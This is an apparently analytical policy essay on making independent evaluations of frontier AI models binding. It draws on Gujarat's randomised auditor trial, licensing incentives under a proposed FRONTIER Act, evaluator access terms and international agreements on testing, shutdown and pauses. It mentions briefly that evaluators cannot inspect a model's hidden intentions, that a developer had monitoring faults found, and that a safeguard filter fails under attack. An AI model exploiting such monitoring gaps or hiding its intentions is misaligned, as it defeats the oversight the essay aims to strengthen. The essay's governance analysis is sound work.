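The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

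The trial covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, most of them textile factories. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central pool.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
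- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings came closer to the repeated ones.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. Repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it would normally cost to take and analyse the samples, and some auditors evidently hadn't taken them.

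The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported differently under each, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing firms that were more honest. Some false reporting remained, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

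The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the usual spread between readings). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely high readings among the other plants, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap those readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

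Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes because they introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also believe that some of the changes work only in combination. For example, an auditor paid a fixed fee may still want a reputation for leniency if plants choose their own auditors.

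The comparison with AI works well for incentives but less well for measurement. A second team can return to the same chimney with the same instrument and take nearly the same reading. Evaluators can retest a safety filter in a similar way, but they have no equivalent instrument for a model's hidden intentions. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year and hundreds of plants, so it was easy to assign auditors at random. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and an evaluator may need weeks to understand one company's systems.

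Gujarat's experience is also a warning against relying on accreditation. Before the trial, the state certified auditors, rechecked their qualifications every two years, limited them to three consecutive years at a plant and could strike them off for false reports. Auditors still invented results for the plants that paid them. The state's rules look much like those legislators are now writing for AI evaluators.

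### What the FRONTIER Act rewards

To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator must submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models the evaluator assesses achieve acceptable risk mitigation. No current test can ensure how a model will behave, so the Under Secretary would have to interpret this standard loosely to license any evaluator.

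The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on several grounds, including loss of independence, obsolete methods and a material failure to follow the plan. Unsafe models are another ground, unless the IVO can show that it reported the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make.

This defence rewards over-warning. An IVO that lists 40 possible weaknesses, with a repair for each, has protected itself if any of them later proves serious, and no ground for revocation specifically covers false alarms. The developer would then have to guess which few of the 40 mattered, and the regulator would start skimming the findings. Regulations could require an IVO to rank its findings by severity and state its confidence in each. The Under Secretary could also count both missed weaknesses and false alarms when deciding whether to renew a licence.

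Commercial pressure works in the opposite direction and may be stronger. Suppose an IVO's licence is worth $60 million, and reporting a borderline fault creates a one in five chance of losing a client worth $20 million, for an expected cost of $4 million. Staying quiet risks the licence, but if the regulator would discover an unreported fault only 2% of the time, the expected cost is $1.2 million. Reporting has the lower expected cost only if the chance of discovery is above about 7%.

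The bill lets the Under Secretary raise that chance by using extra assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, which is close to what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But it doesn't require these checks, or that a different IVO carry them out. Repeating a random fifth of all tests would raise the expected cost of silence in the example to as much as $12 million.

Revocation may also be too drastic for officials to use. If only two or three IVOs can assess a frontier developer, taking away one licence could leave several companies without an evaluator. A regulator could instead suspend an IVO from one type of test, or make it repeat its recent work at its own expense.

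The bill's immunity from lawsuits adds to the pressure on IVOs to reassure. If a catastrophe occurs, people harmed by a model can't sue the licensed IVO that assessed it unless they were injured or bereaved and can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the bill's rules and the government's guidance can't be guilty of wilful misconduct. A careless IVO could therefore lose its licence, but it would not have to pay damages.

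Some immunity is justified because many capable evaluators would stay away without it. A small nonprofit could not survive a lawsuit over thousands of deaths, and few insurers would cover that risk. But the immunity covers only losses connected with a catastrophe that has happened. If an IVO wrongly reports a danger and a developer loses sales, nothing in the provision stops the developer from suing. The evaluator therefore has more legal protection when it misses a danger than when it warns of one that isn't there. Congress could correct this by also protecting good-faith warnings supported by evidence.

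### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding, with a regulator assigning evaluators | An evaluator can report bad news without losing a fee or a client | The company still controls access unless the law guarantees it |
| Several evaluators | Different methods find different faults | They may share the same blind spots, and each needs staff time from the company |
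| Staff-level access | Evaluators can examine internal systems and unreleased models | They may grow close to the company and will learn its secrets |
| Publication rights | Outsiders can check the reasoning and see bad results | Redactions can remove the evidence, and a published test can still be a poor one |
| Accreditation | It keeps out unqualified evaluators | A qualified evaluator can still shade its findings |
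| A second opinion before a stop | It removes most false alarms | It adds delay and misses slightly more real dangers |

Pooled funding with assignment has the best experimental support, but it has to come with a legal right of access. An evaluator assigned by the regulator will still find little if the developer gives it only four days and a limited account. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs a right to the unredacted records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A small change to the bill could add a central fund, financed by charging each developer a fee that doesn't depend on which evaluator it gets.

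Random assignment would need adjusting because the field is so small. A regulator could keep a list of evaluators qualified for each kind of test, assign one of them to a developer for two or three years, and pick a different one at random for repeat tests. The assigned evaluator would have time to learn the company's systems, while the one repeating the tests would have no relationship with the company to protect.

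Charnock and colleagues propose a fairly complete set of terms for staff-level access. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The company would grant requests for further access by default and give a specific reason for any refusal. Evaluators would work at the company continuously, because its models and safeguards can change within weeks of a review.

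Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could correct errors and redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. To protect trade secrets, evaluators would use the developer's devices and take few records away. They would also disclose conflicts of interest, and might have to wait before taking a job with the developer or a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

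The proposal would also make a named senior employee responsible for the company's response to a finding, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board. The company would publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it refuses any others. Developers' existing agreements with evaluators appear to lack such a duty to respond.

The arrangement is voluntary, so it still relies on the company to keep its word. The paper does not define which concerns are serious enough to go to the board, and it postpones escalating concerns to a government body until a later stage. A legislature could adopt most of the terms as statutory minimums and require serious findings to go to the regulator from the start. It would then be illegal for a developer to end an evaluator's access, which today only means ending a contract.

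### Whether legal force makes people less candid

If findings are binding, evaluators might become too cautious. When one sentence in a report can delay a model by a month, the company's lawyers will contest that sentence, and the evaluator may start leaving out anything it can't prove. It would most often leave out early suspicions, which may be the most useful thing an experienced evaluator has to offer.

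Companies might become guarded too. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations to channels evaluators can't see. Companies also worry that a frank report will end up in court. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach of its systems. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that invites scrutiny takes on this risk while a more secretive rival avoids it, so some developers may withdraw or offer less access.

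That last problem is an argument for compulsion, since a duty on every frontier developer removes the advantage of staying out. But compulsion doesn't make people talk freely, so evaluators would have to rely more on system records and their own tests, and less on what staff chose to tell them.

Findings without legal force can still produce quick results. Anthropic fixed one of the monitoring faults that METR found in March within 24 hours, although METR's report describes no formal procedure for escalating a concern if Anthropic had refused. But the repair was presumably cheap, and Anthropic had invited METR to look for this kind of fault, so the quick fix is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a finding that would cost it a month's sales.

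Gujarat shows how an audit system can decay when nobody acts on findings. The regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it mostly gave them only a token review. Industry then asked a court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following up on them, and lost. The regulator did punish plants on other evidence, and in the year before the experiment it cut off water or electricity to about one in ten. Once auditors reported more honestly, the plants with the most to fear from the regulator reduced their pollution the most. The experiment didn't vary the penalties, so it can't show how much they contributed, but those plants probably wouldn't have spent money on cleaner water if a bad report had carried no risk.

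A statute can protect candour and still make findings binding. It could let evaluators raise early concerns privately, with no automatic consequence, and reserve legal force for formal findings that meet a published standard of evidence. It could also bar the regulator from penalising an employee or the company on the basis of what the employee tells an evaluator in an interview, while leaving test results and system records fully usable. American law similarly bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The protection for interviews should not cover deliberate lies, and a company should not be able to shield an incriminating record by having an employee describe it to an evaluator first.

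## Setting the duty by international agreement

A developer that cannot release a model in one country can usually release it in another. After a European withdrawal order, for example, it could still offer the model elsewhere, and a biological weapon made there with the model's help could cause an outbreak in Europe. The developer could also move its training and internal use to a country that does not impose the duty.

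Governments also hesitate to bind their own developers while a rival country's developers remain free. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A shared duty would ease both problems if enough countries joined and each could check on the others. Governments agreed on two main texts on frontier AI in 2026, but neither creates such a duty.

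### The September call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. Its 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, 2026), so the signatories do not include the home governments of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

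The leaders call on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. Although they use the word "mandatory", they address the request to companies and do not undertake to pass laws. They also don't specify what should happen when a model fails.

Governments and regional organisations are to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. The leaders also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

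That last phrase contains the call's only trigger, and it would lead only to a meeting. Governments would still have to decide what the thresholds are and who measures them. The trigger also depends on what a model can do, not on whether its safeguards work, so a filter that failed 30 times in 100 would not lead to a meeting unless the model had also crossed a threshold. A meeting could still be useful, since the developer's home government would have to explain itself to the others.

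The day after the launch, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). The heads of two American developers were more receptive. At the Security Council on 23 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that let states assess frontier models. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

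### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron of France convened governments, developers and researchers on 9 November, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies alongside nine governments as signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

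Canada's first list had only six governments but added a Japanese company, Sakana AI, and four civil-society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The declaration remains open to new signatories, which may explain why the Dutch list has more governments but not why it omits Sakana AI.

The US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States did not sign the declaration. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and xAI is on neither list. Google, Meta and xAI had all signed the White House accord six weeks earlier.

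| Undertaking | Who gives it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | No deadline |
| Support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | Developers | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements" |
| Build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use | Developers | No stated occasion for using them |
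| Comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories | An authority has to have set or recognised a standard |
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format | All signatories | Only findings that are not sensitive |
| Give whistleblowers secure, confidential channels | Governments | Only for concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

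The shutdown clause covers training and internal use, which many laws do not. But a developer complies with the clause by installing an off switch, even if it leaves the model running after an evaluator proves that a safeguard has failed.

The declaration's strongest promise is strict compliance. If Britain passed a law requiring developers to fix the problems evaluators find, OpenAI and Anthropic would already have agreed to obey it under official oversight. They would have to obey it anyway, so the promise would mainly make it awkward for them to oppose such a law.

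Evaluators may benefit most from the whistleblower clause, because it covers "other relevant stakeholders" as well as employees. If a company redacted an evaluator's finding, the evaluator could presumably take it to a participating government, once that government had set up the reporting channel.

The declaration therefore obliges no one to act on a finding. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and Japan's prime minister stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the content but told Global News that the declaration would never work without regulators to follow up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Britain plans to put AI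 at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027, which gives the signatories a chance to add a binding duty and a way to enforce it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's public position is closer to the September call than America's is. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry wants the UN to play the main role in governing AI. In a paper submitted to a UN meeting in July, China proposed a global standard and system for testing the cybersecurity risks of large models. In the same paper, China asserted every country's right to choose its own path in developing AI, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026). China might therefore accept a common test and still refuse to let foreigners decide what happens after a bad result.

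China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and by November it had 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that it will focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in poorer countries. The reported focus does not include inspecting developers.

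At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

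None of this concerns what a developer must do after a failed test. Even the incident channel depends on rules that may not exist in either country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its major companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The United States still has no national rule requiring such reports.

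Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that when leaders endorse an agreement, they create only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through. Domestic law could therefore come first. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. An American duty to repair would address part of that concern and give American negotiators something to ask China to match.

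### Four ways to bind a developer across borders

International law mostly binds governments, so a finding can have no effect either because a government declines to enforce it or because the company declines to obey it.

In the simplest arrangement, governments sign a treaty and each writes the duty into its own law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in 2024. Its signatories included eleven countries and the EU around the time Canada signed in February 2025, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*. Each party must assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. But for private companies, a party can either apply the treaty's rules directly or take "other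 appropriate measures". The treaty doesn't cover national security or most research on systems that haven't been released.

If a party ignored evidence that one of its developers' safeguards had failed, the others could raise this at a conference of the parties and try to negotiate. The treaty provides no inspectors and no penalty. A treaty on frontier models would have to define the duty much more precisely, for example by requiring each party to prohibit the release of any model that fails a prescribed test.

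Under mutual recognition, regulators accept each other's evaluations, which spares developers from repeating similar tests in every country and makes better use of scarce evaluators. Aviation works this way under the 1944 Chicago Convention. Each country accepts the others' airworthiness certificates if these meet minimum international standards.

Regulators around the world relied heavily on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, so one regulator's mistake spread to many countries. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft first, and Europe and many other countries followed before the United States did. European officials then did their own assessment before letting it fly again. An AI agreement could allow for such mistakes by requiring every participating country to hold back a model that failed a test in any one of them until somebody resolved the failure.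 If a model passed in one country, regulators elsewhere would still be free to run their own tests.

Countries can also make access to their markets depend on an accepted evaluation, as some have done in aviation. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, audits governments on how well they supervise their airlines, and in 2015 it published a warning about serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision. ICAO had no power to ground aircraft, but Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the American regulator barred them from starting new services to the United States. Thailand recertified its airlines and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the American restriction lasted until 2025.

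The pressure this would put on an AI developer depends on how much it could lose. Suppose a company earns $185 million a day, including $18.5 million from a new model that has failed a test, and makes a fifth of all its sales in participating countries. If those countries exclude only the failed model, the company loses $3.7 million a day there and can still earn $14.8 million a day by selling it elsewhere. If they exclude all its products until it holds the model back everywhere, it risks losing $37 million a day. That threat would usually be enough to make the company comply, but carrying it out would also cut off customers who depend on the company's older and safer models.

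The company's home government might also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A market rule is easier to defend if it applies equally to domestic developers and if many countries adopt it together.

The last possibility is an international inspectorate, for which nuclear safeguards are the usual model. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. If inspectors find a breach, the agency's board calls on the country to remedy it and reports the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

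Iran shows how slow this can be. The board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Council the following February. The Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium in July 2006 and imposed sanctions in December, but Iran continued for years, until it accepted limits in negotiations. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In both cases the inspectors warned other governments but could not make either country stop.

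An AI inspectorate modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would be weakest in the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. Both are among the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises. It does not require those five to accept the same inspections as other states, and each of them can veto Security Council action.

Inspectors can have direct power over companies. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, the European Commission inspects civil nuclear material and can put a company that breaks the rules under outside administration for up to four months. It did this to a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, in 1990, and the company's challenge in court failed. But the governments involved had already agreed to be bound by a common court, and the United States and China share no such court.

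The table applies each method to a developer that ignores a finding that its filter fails 30 times in 100.

| Method | What happens to the developer | What happens if its home government protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty written into national law | Its home regulator enforces the repair | Other parties can protest and negotiate |
| Mutual recognition | Participating regulators hold the model back | It can sell the model at home and in countries outside the scheme |
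| Conditional market access | It loses sales in participating countries | The sales are still lost, but the home government may retaliate |
| Inspectorate | Inspectors report it, or give it orders if the treaty allows | The dispute goes to a political body that the home government may be able to block |

Conditional market access is the only one of these options that costs the developer money without its home government's help, and countries can start it without the United States or China. It does little about a model that a company uses only internally.

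### Treaties that would halt development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require member states to ensure that a model's development paused if government safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, determined that its risk was unacceptable. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo evaluation, including deliberate attacks by testers. Their developers would have to undergo security and governance audits, which accredited private bodies could carry out. The institutes would have to be convinced that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk, and could demand a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below a stated level.

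In the invented case, the evaluator's 30 successful attacks would go to the institute, and the developer would have to persuade it that the remaining risk was acceptable. If the developer failed, its government would have to order the pause, using powers the treaty required it to create. This is a sensible division of work, since private auditors supply the evidence, a public body judges it and a government compels the company. The drafters would still have to decide what happens when an institute isn't convinced but can't show that the risk is unacceptable, and whose judgement counts if the American and Chinese institutes disagree.

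A stricter draft by Scher and colleagues (2025) would restrict AI development whether or not evaluators had reported a bad finding. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes the draft's two pillars as controls on chips and restrictions on research. The draft would prohibit training with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American threshold and a tenth of Europe's, and would require monitoring of clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Companies could continue to offer their existing models. A technical body with staff from some of the signatory countries would verify compliance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of technical and legal controls to prevent training above a critical amount of computing power.

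These limits are easier to apply than a duty based on evaluations, but they would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones. They would also give a developer no reason to repair the filter on a model it already sells.

### Checking on a rival

Many governments would doubt that they could detect cheating. Inspectors can count chips, but a developer can use the same chips to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. A developer could also train a model in secret, and better methods keep reducing the computing power that training requires.

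*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause AI development as a game between a leading country and a follower. Cooperation can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other country has less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months.

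A simpler invented example shows why. Suppose a secret project that starts when a pause begins would need 12 months to catch up, and the computing power available to such projects doubles every year. A project that starts a year later would need six months, and one that starts after two years would need three. If inspectors take four months to notice a project and governments take two more to respond, the pause deters cheating for only about a year, because later projects could catch up before governments act. Spending on monitoring would extend that period by speeding up detection.

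A duty to act on findings is less demanding than a general pause. If a developer has to keep a model off the market for 30 days while it repairs a filter, a rival government can see whether the model has been released, and can test the repaired version like any other customer. It would still be hard to confirm that the developer complies when it uses the model internally. The treaty could require computing providers to report how much computing power their customers use, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends, but a developer with its own data centres would have to report its own use.

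Governments will also worry about what inspectors might learn. Russia and the United States addressed this concern in New START, a nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 2011, by letting inspectors count warheads under covers that hid their design. Under a similar AI treaty, each country's own institute could test its developers' models while foreign inspectors watched the procedure without seeing the weights. Such an arrangement can still break down, as New START's did. Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, the United States responded by withholding information of its own, and no higher authority could make either side resume.

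### Sovereignty and the race

Trump's objection to a "globalist scheme" and China's insistence on choosing its own path are both about who decides. They apply strongly to an inspectorate that could give orders to American or Chinese companies, but much less to a treaty that sets a minimum result and leaves enforcement to each government. ICAO audits national regulators rather than airlines, and the United States and China both accept those audits. An AI body could likewise check whether a government has tested its developers' models and acted on failures, which would expose fewer trade secrets than inspecting the companies.

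The objection about competition is harder to answer. Bessent argued that keeping a technological lead was America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If an agreement slowed American companies while Chinese ones cheated, the United States would lose some of that protection. Gan's model partly addresses this concern. In the model, a follower advances partly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its initial lead would suggest.

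If the American lead is a year, holding back one model for 30 days would use up about a twelfth of it, even if China did nothing in return and no other American company moved ahead in the meantime. Fear of China is therefore a much better argument against an indefinite pause than against a duty to repair a faulty safeguard.

Smaller companies fear that the leading ones will write the rules. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's request that the US government loosen competition law so that companies could cooperate on safety. In CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), Gomez warned against a few Silicon Valley companies "setting the bar" and then shutting others out. Cohere signed the Paris Declaration two months later, so it seems to accept a common standard but object to a few companies setting it. Governments can reduce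 this risk by writing the tests themselves and paying for smaller developers' evaluations.

A first agreement could be narrow. China has proposed a common test of large models' cybersecurity risks, and both governments have reason to worry about agents that break into computers abroad. Each could promise to hold back any domestically developed model that failed such a test, and to tell the other through the incident channel whenever it held one back. Neither would have to admit foreign inspectors or stop training.
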